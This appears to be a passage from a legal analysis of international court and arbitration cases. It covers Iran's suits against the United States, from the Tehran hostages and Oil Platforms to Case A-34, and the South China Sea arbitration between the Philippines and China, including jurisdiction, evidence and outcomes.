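In September 2025 Russia itself sued Australia and the Netherlands at the ICJ, seeking to overturn a decision by the council of the UN's civil aviation agency that held Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014. Russia has thus been selective about appearing before the Court rather than boycotting it altogether. It stayed away in March 2022, when the judges were about to consider an order to stop fighting, and came back when it had a good jurisdictional argument or a claim of its own.

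### What the ignored order achieved

There is no good evidence that the order changed the course of the war. Russian forces left the area around Kyiv by early April 2022, but their advance on the capital had already failed, and Moscow presented the withdrawal as a gesture in peace talks.

The order was more useful as a legal record. Within three weeks of the invasion, thirteen judges had written that they had seen no evidence of the genocide Russia alleged, and that they doubted such a genocide would justify an invasion anyway. They included Dalveer Bhandari of India, although his government had abstained when the General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw. On 24 March, the leaders of NATO and the G7 called on Russia to comply with the order. Assembly resolutions on human rights in occupied Crimea have also cited it. Governments that had already condemned the invasion could now point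 to a binding decision.

Critics can fairly reply that the episode exposed the Court's weakness twice, first when Russia ignored the order without visible legal consequences, and again when the Court dismissed the claim that had justified it. Other governments may decide to wait out an interim order if the Court's basis for jurisdiction is weak. The Court's refusal to require reports made the order easier to ignore, because Russia never had to explain its conduct to the judges. The Court has since amended its rules on publishing compliance reports, effective February 2026, but the change helps only when the Court has asked for a report.

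Refusing to act in 2022 would also have had drawbacks. The judges would have had to tell a country under invasion that its claim did not even appear to fall within the treaty, nine days after a hearing that Russia had not attended. The stronger criticism is that they ordered a halt to the whole war based on a claim about one of its pretexts. The 2017 order not to aggravate the dispute was much vaguer, but the Court had jurisdiction over the underlying case, and it was the 2017 order that led to a final ruling that the invasion broke a legal duty.

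## Iran's cases against the United States: suing over force under a commercial treaty

On 15 August 1955 the United States and Iran signed the Treaty of Amity, Economic Relations, and Consular Rights. The United States made many such treaties after the Second World War to protect its traders and investors abroad, and this one deals mostly with companies, property and customs duties. Iran was then an American ally. Two years earlier American and British intelligence had helped overthrow its prime minister and strengthen the shah.

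Article XXI(2) of the treaty sends disputes about its interpretation or application to the International Court of Justice if diplomacy has not settled them, unless the two governments choose another peaceful method. The countries broke off diplomatic relations in April 1980, but the treaty stayed in force until October 2019, and each used it to sue the other.

### The Tehran hostages

On 4 November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The United States sued on 29 November, relying on the 1955 treaty and on the diplomatic and consular protocols that it later left. Iran did not appear, but its foreign minister wrote to the Court that the hostages were a marginal part of a larger problem, 25 years of American interference in Iran. The judges answered that Iran could have appeared and made that argument as a defence or counter-claim.

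On 24 May 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran had breached the 1955 treaty and the Vienna conventions on diplomats and consuls, and unanimously ordered it to release the hostages. The judges found Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, and for the occupation once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it, but did not attribute the original seizure to the Iranian state. The United States could rely on the treaty even though it had frozen Iranian assets, because the judges reasoned that a treaty of friendship matters most when the parties fall out. The United States dropped its claim for reparation after the January 1981 settlement that freed the hostages.

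Iran first sued in 1989, after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. It relied mainly on aviation treaties. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on jurisdiction, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. Iran brought its next three cases under the 1955 treaty.

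### Oil Platforms: the attacks of 1987 and 1988

During the Iran-Iraq War, both sides attacked ships in the Persian Gulf. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports about 550 attacks, more than a third of them by Iran's forces. In 1987 the United States placed eleven Kuwaiti tankers under its flag and began to escort them.

A missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, near Kuwait harbour on 16 October 1987. Three days later four American destroyers approached Iran's Reshadat oil complex. They warned the crew of one platform by radio to leave, opened fire, and sent a party aboard to blow up what was left. They then wrecked a second platform, which a Pentagon spokesman described as a "target of opportunity" outside the original plan. On 14 April 1988 the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine near Bahrain, and four days later the US Navy destroyed the Salman and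 Nasr complexes. Iran's national oil company ran all these sites commercially. Iran said production at Salman stopped for four years.

The United States reported both operations to the Security Council as self-defence. It alleged that Iranian forces on the Reshadat platforms had tracked American convoys by radar, coordinated minelaying and helped small boats attack ships. Neither government mentioned the 1955 treaty at the time, but Iran sued under it on 2 November 1992.

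### How a battle became a commercial dispute

Iran first relied on Article I, which promises "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship" between the two countries. Accepting this basis would have let the judges rule directly on any use of force between Iran and the United States. In December 1996 they held that Article I helps to interpret the rest of the treaty but cannot give the Court jurisdiction by itself. They also rejected Article IV(1), which covers how each country treats the other's nationals and companies, as a basis for jurisdiction.

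That left Article X(1), a single sentence guaranteeing freedom of commerce and navigation between the two countries' territories. The United States argued that a commercial treaty did not apply to military attacks. The judges replied that a state can violate a trading right by force as well as by administrative decision. They also read "commerce" broadly to include transporting and storing goods for export, as well as buying and selling them. The court rejected the United States' objection to jurisdiction by fourteen votes to two.

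This ruling made *Oil Platforms* the closest precedent for a lawsuit over a strike on economic infrastructure. A claimant can use a treaty clause written for trade to sue over an attack, but must then prove that the attack interfered with trade.

### The essential security exception

The United States defended the attacks under Article XX(1)(d) of the treaty, which permits measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". In its merits judgment, the International Court of Justice (2003) examined this exception before asking whether the attacks had interfered with any commerce, the opposite of the order it had followed in *Nicaragua*. It explained that the original dispute was about the use of force, and that both governments had stressed the importance of that issue.

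The United States argued that the judges could apply only the words of the treaty's exception, which might cover more than lawful self-defence. It did not claim that the treaty released it from the ordinary rules on force. The judges thought that two countries that had promised each other enduring peace were unlikely to have meant to permit unlawful attacks. The general rules of treaty interpretation also required the judges to consider other law binding both states. They concluded that the exception could not justify an unlawful use of force, so the attacks had to qualify as self-defence.

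The Court also repeated its view from *Nicaragua* that the defendant cannot decide for itself what is "necessary". That view depends on the treaty's wording. Many later treaties instead permit whatever a state "considers" necessary for its security, which leaves judges much less to review.

Several judges objected to this approach. Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, thought the Court should have dismissed Iran's claim under Article X without ruling on self-defence. Green also questioned the Court's method and its conclusions about the scope of the treaty in *The Oil Platforms Case*. The criticism of the method is persuasive, because the ruling on self-defence made no difference to the result. The Court's reading of the exception is easier to defend, because without the law on self-defence the judges would have had no obvious standard for deciding when an armed attack was "necessary".

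### Proving an armed attack

The United States claimed to have defended only itself, not Kuwait or other neutral countries. The official summary, the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), sets out what it therefore had to prove:

- Iran was responsible for attacks on the United States;
- those attacks were serious enough to count as "armed attacks" under the law of self-defence;
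- the American response was necessary and proportionate;
- the platforms were legitimate military targets.

The United States said that Iranian troops had fired a Silkworm missile at the *Sea Isle City* from Iraqi territory they occupied. It produced satellite pictures of the alleged launch sites and a statement by a Kuwaiti officer who had seen missiles in flight. The judges found the pictures unclear and noted that the officer had made his statement ten years later. They had no direct evidence of what type of missile had hit the ship. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired it, but the burden of proof was on the United States, which had not met it. The judges added that nobody could have aimed a Silkworm at a particular ship from more than 100 kilometres away.

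The evidence about the mine that damaged the *Samuel B. Roberts* was stronger. Other mines from the same area had serial numbers matching a series of Iranian mines, including those from an Iranian vessel that American forces had captured in September 1987. The judges called this highly suggestive but not conclusive. They accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence.

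The attacks on the platforms also failed the tests of necessity and proportionality. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about minelaying but never about military activity on the platforms, which made it hard to believe that destroying them was necessary. The attacks of April 1988 were part of a larger operation in which the US Navy also destroyed or disabled two Iranian frigates. The judges considered that operation disproportionate to the damage from one mine, which had not sunk the ship or killed anyone.

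Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, complained that the Court had not said how much proof it required. This is a problem for a government that expects to defend a strike in court. It may decide within days, on intelligence that persuades its own officials, and learn years later that the judges consider the same evidence only suggestive.

### Why Iran won no compensation

After rejecting the American defence, the judges still had to find a breach of Article X before Iran could win. According to the judgment's headnote, in the National Security Archive's copy, they refused to treat the platforms as military installations outside the article's protection. They also accepted that attacks on the platforms could interfere with Iran's exports, but Article X protected only commerce between Iran and the United States.

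When the United States attacked the Reshadat complex on 19 October 1987, neither it nor the connected Resalat complex was producing oil, because Iraq had bombed them three times in the previous year. Iran said it had nearly finished the repairs, but the judges held that losing the chance of future trade was not enough to breach the treaty. Ten days after the attack, President Reagan banned imports of Iranian oil, so the two countries had no direct oil trade to interrupt when the US Navy destroyed the Salman and Nasr complexes in April 1988. Iran argued that European refineries were buying its crude and selling products made from it to the United States. The judges treated this as trade between Iran and Europe, followed by separate trade between Europe and the United States.

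The United States thus escaped liability for the second attack partly because of its own embargo. Rigaux (2003), whom Iran had chosen to sit in the case, discussed the Iraqi damage, the import ban and the indirect trade in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Rigaux*, and saw a contradiction in the reasons for dismissal.

The International Court of Justice announced its decision in *Oil Platforms* (2003), a press release of 6 November 2003. The judges held by fourteen votes to two that the exception did not justify the attacks, but that the attacks had not breached Article X, so the United States owed Iran nothing. They dismissed, by fifteen votes to one, an American counter-claim over Iranian attacks on shipping, because none of the ships had been trading between the two countries.

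Sixteen years after the first attack, Iran had obtained only a finding that the United States had not acted in lawful self-defence. William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2004 that the court could have decided the case without this part of the judgment, and he criticised several of its statements about self-defence.

Under the same reasoning, a claim over a data centre would depend on the centre's customers. The claim would be much stronger if the centre was selling computing services to customers in the attacking state on the day of the strike than if it was still under construction or sanctions had already cut it off from that market.

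### Sanctions and the end of the treaty

In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement gave the Court no jurisdiction, so when the United States began to restore the sanctions, Iran sued under the 1955 treaty. It filed the case, *Alleged Violations*, on 16 July and asked the Court to suspend them until it reached a final decision.

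On 3 October 2018 the Court unanimously granted a small part of this request. It ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exporting medicines, medical devices, food and agricultural goods to Iran, as well as the parts and services Iran needed to keep civil aircraft safe. The judges thought the treaty's exceptions for security and nuclear material might cover some of the other sanctions, so they protected only trade whose interruption could endanger health or lives.

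Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the same day that the United States was ending the treaty, a step he called 39 years overdue. He said existing exemptions for humanitarian goods and flight safety would remain. The treaty required one year's notice, so it expired on 3 October 2019, with two Iranian cases still pending.

The United States continued to appear before the International Court of Justice. It argued that the real dispute was about the nuclear agreement, and that most of the sanctions concerned Iran's trade with other countries. It also accused Iran of abusing the Court's process and relied on the treaty's exceptions. The Court rejected all these objections, the first two unanimously, in *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (judgment of 3 February 2021). But it left for the merits stage the question of whether sanctions on trade with other countries breach the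 treaty. *Oil Platforms* gives the United States a strong argument on that question, at least under Article X, because the Court did not count Iran's indirect oil trade in that case.

The case has moved slowly since then. As of May 2025, the latest step on the International Court of Justice's docket page, *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity*, was an extension of the deadline for the Rejoinder, the last written pleading by the United States. *Case A-34*, an analysis by Doughty Street Chambers, a group of London barristers, listed the case as still pending in May 2026, almost eight years after Iran filed it.

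### Certain Iranian Assets

Iran had brought its other pending case, *Certain Iranian Assets*, on 14 June 2016. American courts had held Iran liable for supporting terrorist attacks, including the 1983 bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut, and Congress had passed laws that let victims collect their damages from frozen Iranian property. In April 2016 the US Supreme Court upheld a law directed at assets of Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi. The bank claimed $1.75 billion in bonds and interest held at Citibank in New York, according to *ICJ Rejects Iran's Bid to Release Assets Frozen by US*, an Associated Press report in Asharq Al-Awsat.

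The treaty protects "companies", so the judges had to decide whether Iran's central bank qualified as one. Iran argued that it did because it bought and managed bonds on the American market. In its final judgment of 30 March 2023, the International Court of Justice (2023) held by ten votes to five that this was not commercial activity and that the court therefore had no jurisdiction over the bank's claim, which accounted for most of the money at stake. The court had already ruled in 2019 that the treaty did not cover Iran's complaints about sovereign immunity, which protects a state and its property from foreign courts.

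Iran did better with the claims about its ordinary companies. The law firm Sidley explains that American law had let creditors seize the companies' property to satisfy judgments in cases in which the companies had played no part. The judges held that this was unreasonable and took property without compensation. They also found a breach of Article X, because the American measures prevented Iranian financial institutions from doing business in the United States. Iran avoided the problem it had faced in *Oil Platforms* because this business would have taken place on American territory.

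The United States again invoked the essential security exception without success, this time to defend a 2012 executive order that froze Iranian assets, but the order's stated reasons did not include security. The United States also argued that Iran had "unclean hands", meaning that its own wrongdoing should bar its claim. The judges found the connection between the alleged wrongdoing and the claim too weak, and noted that the Court had never recognised such a rule as part of general international law.

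The Court gave the two governments 24 months to agree on compensation, but they did not. It then set deadlines of 25 November 2026 for Iran's written argument on the amount and 25 August 2027 for the American reply, according to Fakti.bg's *UN court sets deadlines for Iran and US to submit submissions*. The Court is therefore unlikely to set an amount before 2028. The United States ignored Nicaragua's compensation claim in 1988, but this time it asked for nine months to prepare its reply because it had changed its legal team.

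### A possible case over Soleimani

The end of the 1955 treaty left Iran without its usual route to the ICJ. One alternative is the Protected Persons Convention of 1973, which requires states to prevent and punish attacks on diplomats and certain other officials. An American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020. In January 2024 Iran announced that it had twice invited the United States to negotiate over the killing under the convention and planned to go to the ICJ.

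Under Article 13, a claimant must first try negotiation and then request arbitration. It can sue at the ICJ only if the two sides cannot agree within six months on how to organise the arbitration. Both countries joined the convention without reservations.

The larger difficulty is showing that the convention covered Soleimani, who was not a head of state or a foreign minister. EJIL: Talk!'s *Threat of ICJ Claim Based on Soleimani Assassination Remains a Card* suggests that he may have been on a special mission, a temporary diplomatic visit agreed to by the host state. Iraq's then prime minister said that Soleimani had come to deliver a message about talks with Saudi Arabia, but Pompeo denied this. Even if Soleimani was on a special mission, the United States could argue that only Iraq owed him protection, that the laws of war applied instead, or that it did not know why he was there. Doughty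 Street Chambers listed no case over his death among the proceedings pending at the ICJ in May 2026. Any judgment would concern the killing of an official rather than an attack on a building.

### Case A-34 and the pledge of 1981

On 22 June 2025 American bombers and submarines attacked Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel had begun attacking Iran nine days earlier, and the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. Galbraith (2025), in *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, considers that justification doubtful because it depends on whether Israel's own attack was lawful self-defence.

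Iran took this dispute to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, which the two countries created under the Algiers Accords, the hostage settlement of January 1981. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three. Private citizens had to file their claims by January 1982, and the tribunal has finished with them. Disputes between the governments about the accords themselves, known as A cases, have no filing deadline. Mizan, the Iranian judiciary's news agency, reported in May 2026 that Iran had registered such a case, A-34, in February or March.

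Iran relies on paragraph 1 of the accords' General Declaration, in which the United States pledged that its policy was and would remain "not to intervene, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs". Iran has not published its claim. According to the Iranian news agency ABNA's *Iran Sues the United States at the Hague Arbitration Court*, the claim also covers sanctions and threats of force, and Iran seeks an end to the interference, guarantees against repetition and full compensation.

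The United States would probably answer as it did in Case A-30, which Iran brought under the same paragraph in 1996 over economic sanctions and alleged covert operations. It called the pledge a "general political commitment" that created no legal duty, and argued that paragraph 1 contains no specific obligation and no standard by which to judge American policy. It also relied on the drafting history and on how both governments had behaved since 1981.

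Aceris Law's *Could Iran Bring the U.S. to Arbitration Over Its Iran Strikes?* (2026) disagrees, noting that paragraph 17 of the same declaration sends disputes about the interpretation or performance of "any provision" to binding arbitration, which suggests that paragraph 1 has legal effect. This helps Iran on jurisdiction, but a tribunal with the power to interpret a promise may still find that the promise was only political. The wording supports both sides, since "pledges" suggests an obligation while "policy" suggests something a government may change.

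Iran must also show that the strikes interfered in its internal affairs. In Case A-30 the United States presented its conduct as a response to threats to international peace, and it could describe an attack on a nuclear programme in the same way. The law professor Andreas Zimmermann has argued that such an attack still interferes with Iran's choices about energy and defence. The United States can reply that Iran gave up some of those choices when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its duties to cooperate with inspectors.

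Iran would have a stronger case over the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump urged Iranians to "take over your government", which is hard to separate from Iran's internal affairs. Mizan's report describes A-34 as a case about the June 2025 war, though Doughty Street Chambers thought it might also cover the 2026 operations. Proving that the attacks happened should be much easier than in Case A-30, because the United States has publicly acknowledged them.

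Delay is a more immediate problem. Case A-30 is still pending after thirty years, and the tribunal takes cases between the governments in order. Doughty Street Chambers therefore expects no early ruling in A-34 and warns that even a request for interim measures could take years. An article republished by Mondaq reports that the tribunal heard the largest of Iran's older claims in 2019 and was still considering its decision. These claims mostly concern military equipment that Iran bought before its 1979 revolution.

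If Iran wins, the accords allow it to ask the courts of any country to enforce the award under that country's law, a treaty right that winners at the ICJ do not have. But few governments would want to seize American property for Iran. In 2020 the tribunal ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return several items, including a Stradivarius violin, and it is not clear whether the United States has complied. Iran obtained more by negotiation in 2016, when the United States paid it $400 million in cash to settle part of another claim, at almost the same time as Iran released five American prisoners.

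In November 2026 an Iranian judiciary official announced $290 billion in awards against the United States, made by Iran's domestic courts rather than a court in The Hague. *Iran seeks $290 billion in damages against the US* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Khaleej Times, also says that a memorandum the two governments signed in June provides for a reconstruction plan for Iran worth at least $300 billion.

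## The South China Sea arbitration: compulsory proceedings without China

China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei have overlapping claims in the South China Sea. In April 2012 the Philippine navy tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles west of the Philippine island of Luzon. Chinese government ships intervened, and from May they repeatedly kept Filipino fishermen out. On 22 January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). China refused to take part, and on 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled against it on almost every point.

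### Consent by joining a treaty

China has no optional-clause declaration, but in June 1996 it ratified UNCLOS, which includes compulsory dispute settlement. If talks fail to settle a dispute between two members over what the convention means or how it applies, either can start proceedings alone. Article 287 lets each member choose between the ICJ, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg and two kinds of arbitration. China and the Philippines had chosen none of them, so the convention treated both as having accepted arbitration under its Annex VII.

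No member can opt out of the whole system. Article 297 automatically removes some disputes about fishing and marine research, and Article 298 lets a member exclude further subjects by declaration:

- sea boundaries, and historic bays or titles;
- military activities, and some kinds of law enforcement at sea;
- disputes that the Security Council is handling.

China excluded all of these on 25 August 2006, in a single sentence reproduced in WIPO's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*. This was more than six years before the Philippines filed, so the exclusions applied to the case. They also prevent China from bringing such disputes against other members. China did not need to exclude disputes over who owns an island, because UNCLOS has no rules on that question.

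### Fifteen submissions that avoided ownership and boundaries

The Philippines therefore could not ask who owned the reefs or where the sea boundary ran. Its lawyers instead asked what rights the reefs would give any owner.

Under UNCLOS, land that stands naturally above water at high tide has a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. A full island also has a continental shelf, which covers only the seabed, and an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) of up to 200 nautical miles, in which the coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources. Under Article 121(3), rocks that "cannot sustain human habitation or economic life of their own" have neither of these larger zones. A low-tide elevation, which is above water only at low tide, has no zones of its own.

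If none of the disputed reefs and islets could generate a 200-mile zone, China would have no zone overlapping the Philippine one in the areas at issue. The tribunal could then decide who had rights to the resources there without drawing a boundary or ruling on who owned the reefs and islets. The Philippines based most of its fifteen submissions, or formal requests, on this argument.

| Submission | What the Philippines asked the tribunal to find | Jurisdiction, 2015 | Result, 2016 |
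|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | China's rights at sea come from UNCLOS, and its wider historic claims have no effect | Deferred | Won |
| 3, 7 | Scarborough Shoal and three Spratly reefs have no EEZ | Upheld | Won |
| 4, 6 | Several other reefs are low-tide elevations | Upheld | Won in part |
| 5 | Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal lie in the Philippine EEZ | Deferred | Won |
| 8–9 | China interfered with Philippine resources and failed to stop Chinese boats from fishing there | Deferred | Won |
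| 10 | China unlawfully stopped traditional fishing at Scarborough Shoal | Upheld | Won |
| 11 | China failed to protect the marine environment | Upheld | Won |
| 12 | China's building on Mischief Reef was unlawful | Deferred | Won |
| 13 | Chinese ships created a serious risk of collision | Upheld | Won |
| 14 | China aggravated the dispute after January 2013 | Deferred | Won on island-building only |
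| 15 | China must respect Philippine rights in future | Deferred | No further declaration needed |

The Philippines asked only for declarations. It did not ask for money.

### How the case proceeded without China

China returned the Philippine notice on 19 February 2013 and named no arbitrator. Under Annex VII, each side names one of the five arbitrators and the two sides agree on the other three. The Philippines named Rüdiger Wolfrum, a German judge. Because China did not take part, the president of the Hamburg tribunal, Shunji Yanai of Japan, appointed the other four: Stanislaw Pawlak of Poland, Jean-Pierre Cot of France, Alfred Soons of the Netherlands and, as presiding arbitrator, Thomas Mensah of Ghana. Yanai's first choice to preside, a Sri Lankan, had withdrawn. Chinese officials later complained that a Japanese judge had picked a tribunal with no Asian member, but China had given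 up its chance to name one arbitrator and help choose three others.

These five people decided the case. Many accounts attribute the ruling to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, including *Ten Years of the South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026), a commentary from the Indian defence think tank IDSA. According to the court's page on the case, *The South China Sea Arbitration*, it "served as Registry". It passed on documents, held the parties' deposits and organised the hearings.

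China sent the tribunal's letters back and paid none of the costs, so the Philippines paid both halves. On 7 December 2014, eight days before its written defence was due, China published its objections in the *Position Paper of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (2014). It insisted that publishing the paper did not amount to taking part. The arbitrators still treated the paper as a formal objection to jurisdiction and held a separate hearing on that question in July 2015, although the Philippines had opposed splitting the case.

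Annex VII, like Article 53 of the ICJ Statute, does not let a party win automatically because its opponent is absent. *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), the Permanent Court of Arbitration's final award, describes how the arbitrators tested the Philippines' claims. They sent it 26 written questions and raised jurisdictional problems that China had not mentioned. They appointed their own experts on hydrography, coral reefs and navigation. To find out what the reefs had looked like before anyone built on them, they obtained nineteenth-century British naval surveys, Japanese records captured in the Second World War and French records from the 1930s.

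The arbitrators could do more to check the facts than the ICJ had in *Nicaragua*, because much of the evidence was in archives and satellite images. They asked China for a copy of any study it had done on the environmental effects of its construction, but China did not reply.

### China's objections and the 2015 award

China's main objection was that the case was really about sovereignty over the islands. A state has rights at sea only because it owns the nearby land, so China argued that nobody could judge whether its maritime claims were excessive before deciding what land it owned. It accused the Philippines of having "cunningly packaged" a territorial dispute. It also complained that the Philippines had singled out a few Chinese-held reefs from the Spratly Islands, which China claims as a whole, while leaving out the largest island, Itu Aba, which Taiwan controls.

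The tribunal answered that two countries can have several disputes at once. It could assume that China owned every disputed feature and still decide what maritime zones those features had. To address the complaint about selection, it asked the Philippines for evidence on Itu Aba and other Spratly features, and it eventually ruled on them too.

A recent precedent favored China. In March 2015 another UNCLOS tribunal refused, by three votes to two, to decide whether the United Kingdom was the "coastal state" of the Chagos Archipelago, because the real dispute with Mauritius was about sovereignty. Wolfrum sat on that tribunal too and dissented. The South China Sea tribunal distinguished the case by reasoning that a ruling for Mauritius would have implied a view on who owned Chagos, while a ruling on the size of a reef's maritime zones implied nothing about ownership. The difference is real, but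 the award did weaken China's position in the wider dispute by making the islands it claims worth much less.

China also relied on its 2006 exclusion of boundary disputes. Courts dividing a sea between two states routinely decide what zones each island has, so China argued that the Philippines had split a boundary dispute into pieces and submitted some of them. The tribunal held that a question that arises in drawing a boundary is not necessarily a boundary dispute. Two states need a boundary only where their zones overlap, and they can disagree about whether a zone exists. But if even one Spratly island had a 200-mile zone reaching Mischief Reef, the tribunal might have lacked jurisdiction over several submissions, so it postponed deciding whether it had jurisdiction over those until it had examined the islands.

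China also objected that the two governments had agreed, in joint statements and in a 2002 declaration between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to settle their disputes by negotiation. Under Article 281 of UNCLOS, such an agreement can block compulsory proceedings. The tribunal held that the 2002 declaration was a political document and did not exclude other procedures. It also found that the two sides had discussed how to settle the dispute. The Philippines had wanted talks with all the states concerned, while China had insisted on bilateral ones.

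On 29 October 2015 the tribunal unanimously upheld jurisdiction over seven of the Philippines' submissions, deferred its decision on seven others and told the Philippines to narrow the last. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the award "null and void" the next day in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2015).

Some scholars agree with China. Stefan Talmon, a professor of international law at Bonn, argued before the tribunal ruled that the claims were outside its jurisdiction or otherwise inadmissible. The Chinese Society of International Law published a book-length critique of both awards in 2018. Nong Hong, who directs a Washington research institute, argues in *South China Sea Arbitration at 10* (2026) that China does not reject compulsory settlement as such but insists that it stay within the limits of states' consent. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN first published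 her article. The position paper supports her description of China's policy, since in it China accepted UNCLOS's compulsory procedures in general and denied only that they covered this case.

China accepted Article 288(4) of UNCLOS, which lets a tribunal decide disputes about its own jurisdiction, and this makes it harder for China to ignore the South China Sea award. Under international law, an award may be void if the arbitrators exceeded their powers. The ICJ examined and rejected such claims in cases it decided in 1960 and 1991, and it had jurisdiction over both states each time. China itself declared the South China Sea award void, without seeking a ruling from another court.

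### The nine-dash line

Chinese maps show a dashed line, usually called the nine-dash line, around most of the South China Sea. China first published an official map with such a line in 1948. It has never stated precisely what it claims inside the line, so the arbitrators had to infer the claim from China's conduct before they could decide whether the exclusion of "historic titles" applied.

The tribunal held that a historic title means sovereignty over an area of sea. China said it respected freedom of navigation and overflight in the South China Sea, which would make little sense if it regarded everything inside the nine-dash line as its territorial waters. Its officials also usually used a Chinese term for historic rights, not the term for historic title in the Chinese text of UNCLOS. A Chinese diplomatic note of 2011 referred to "historic titles", but the tribunal attributed this to translation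 or loose drafting. It concluded that China claimed special rights to fish, oil and other resources, and that China's 2006 declaration did not exclude a dispute about those rights from arbitration.

China's relatively moderate claim thus left it more exposed to the tribunal's jurisdiction than a claim to own the whole sea might have. The arbitrators said they did not need to decide whether the exclusion would cover such a broad claim.

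On the merits, the tribunal held that UNCLOS divides control over resources so completely that older rights to resources in another state's EEZ survived only if the convention preserved them. It also doubted that China had ever had such rights. Peace Palace Library's *The South China Sea Arbitration (12 July 2016) PCA Case No. 2013-19* summarises the finding that, before UNCLOS, the waters beyond the territorial sea were high seas where ships of any country could fish. Chinese boats that fished there were using a freedom everyone had. To acquire a special right, China would have had to exclude others from the resources and have other states accept this, and the tribunal found no evidence that it had.

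Hong considers this too restrictive for a semi-enclosed sea with a long history of Chinese activity, and thinks historic rights should also be judged under general international law. Her argument has some support in the text, because UNCLOS does not expressly abolish every historic right. But the tribunal had good evidence against it from the negotiations over the convention, in which China had strongly opposed making coastal states share their new zones with foreign fleets that had traditionally fished there.

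### Rocks, reefs and the meaning of an island

The tribunal classified each reef by its natural condition, because a state cannot turn a low-tide elevation into an island by piling sand on it. It found that Mischief Reef, Subi Reef, Hughes Reef, Second Thomas Shoal and the southern Gaven Reef were low-tide elevations. The Philippines had said the same of the northern Gaven Reef and McKennan Reef, but the tribunal found that parts of both stood above high tide.

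The arbitrators then had to decide whether any of the larger Spratly islands could sustain human habitation or an economic life. They read this phrase strictly, requiring an island to have the natural capacity to support a stable community, or economic activity that did not depend on outside supplies or consist only of extracting resources. Fishermen had camped on Itu Aba and Japanese companies had dug guano there, but the arbitrators did not count either as a settled community with its own economy. They gave little weight to present conditions, because every government in the area had tried to make its outposts more habitable.

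Itu Aba is about 1.4 kilometres long and has trees and fresh water. Taiwan published evidence that people could live on it and invited the arbitrators to visit, but they did not go. The arbitrators considered Taiwan's evidence and the expert reports on soil and groundwater that the Philippines submitted in response. They held that Itu Aba was legally a rock, as was every other Spratly feature above high tide.

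This finding was probably the most consequential in the case and the most open to legal criticism. The wording of Article 121(3) is vague, and Japan, France and the United States all claim large zones around very small islands. A somewhat looser test could have given Itu Aba a 200-mile zone overlapping the Philippine one, and the tribunal would then have had to drop several submissions as boundary disputes.

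### Fishing, construction and damage to the reefs

Because no Chinese zone overlapped the area, Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal fell within the Philippine EEZ and continental shelf. China had breached Philippine rights there by obstructing an oil survey at Reed Bank, extending a fishing ban to the area and failing to stop its boats from fishing. It had also built on Mischief Reef without Philippine permission, first structures, starting in 1995, and later an artificial island of about 5.6 square kilometres. The tribunal declared the construction unlawful but did not order China to remove the island.

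The tribunal treated Scarborough Shoal differently because the shoal has rocks above high tide and therefore its own territorial sea. Without deciding who owned the shoal, the tribunal held that both Filipinos and Chinese had traditionally fished there and that whichever state was sovereign had to respect this. China had therefore acted unlawfully by shutting Filipinos out completely, as the Philippines would have if it had shut out the Chinese. The tribunal also found that in April and May 2012 Chinese ships near the shoal had broken the international rules for avoiding collisions by crossing the path of Philippine vessels at high speed.

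The tribunal found that Chinese fishing crews had taken endangered turtles, corals and giant clams, sometimes breaking up the reef with their boats' propellers to reach the clams, and that the Chinese authorities knew and failed to stop them. It also found that dredging and building on seven reefs had caused severe and lasting harm to the coral. Chinese officials said that scientific studies had guided the work, but neither the tribunal nor its experts could find an adequate environmental assessment.

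Most of that construction took place while the case was pending. States must not aggravate a dispute while a tribunal is deciding it, and the arbitrators held that China had aggravated this one by building a large island in the Philippine EEZ, permanently damaging the reefs, and destroying evidence of their natural condition, which was one of the questions before the tribunal.

### Why one dispute was military and the other was not

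In 1999 the Philippines ran an old naval ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground on Second Thomas Shoal, and it has kept marines aboard ever since. China says the Philippines blamed technical difficulties and repeatedly promised to tow the ship away. In March 2014 Chinese vessels began blocking the marines' supplies, and the Philippines added this to its claim that China had aggravated the dispute.

Article 298 excludes disputes "concerning military activities". The tribunal held that the dispute itself must be about military activities, and that a state's use of its armed forces in the background is not enough. At Second Thomas Shoal the Philippines had marines on a warship, and China had sent naval and coastguard ships to surround them. The arbitrators considered this an obvious military confrontation and declined jurisdiction over it. They applied the military exception in China's favour even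 though China was absent and its position paper had argued only the boundary exception in any detail.

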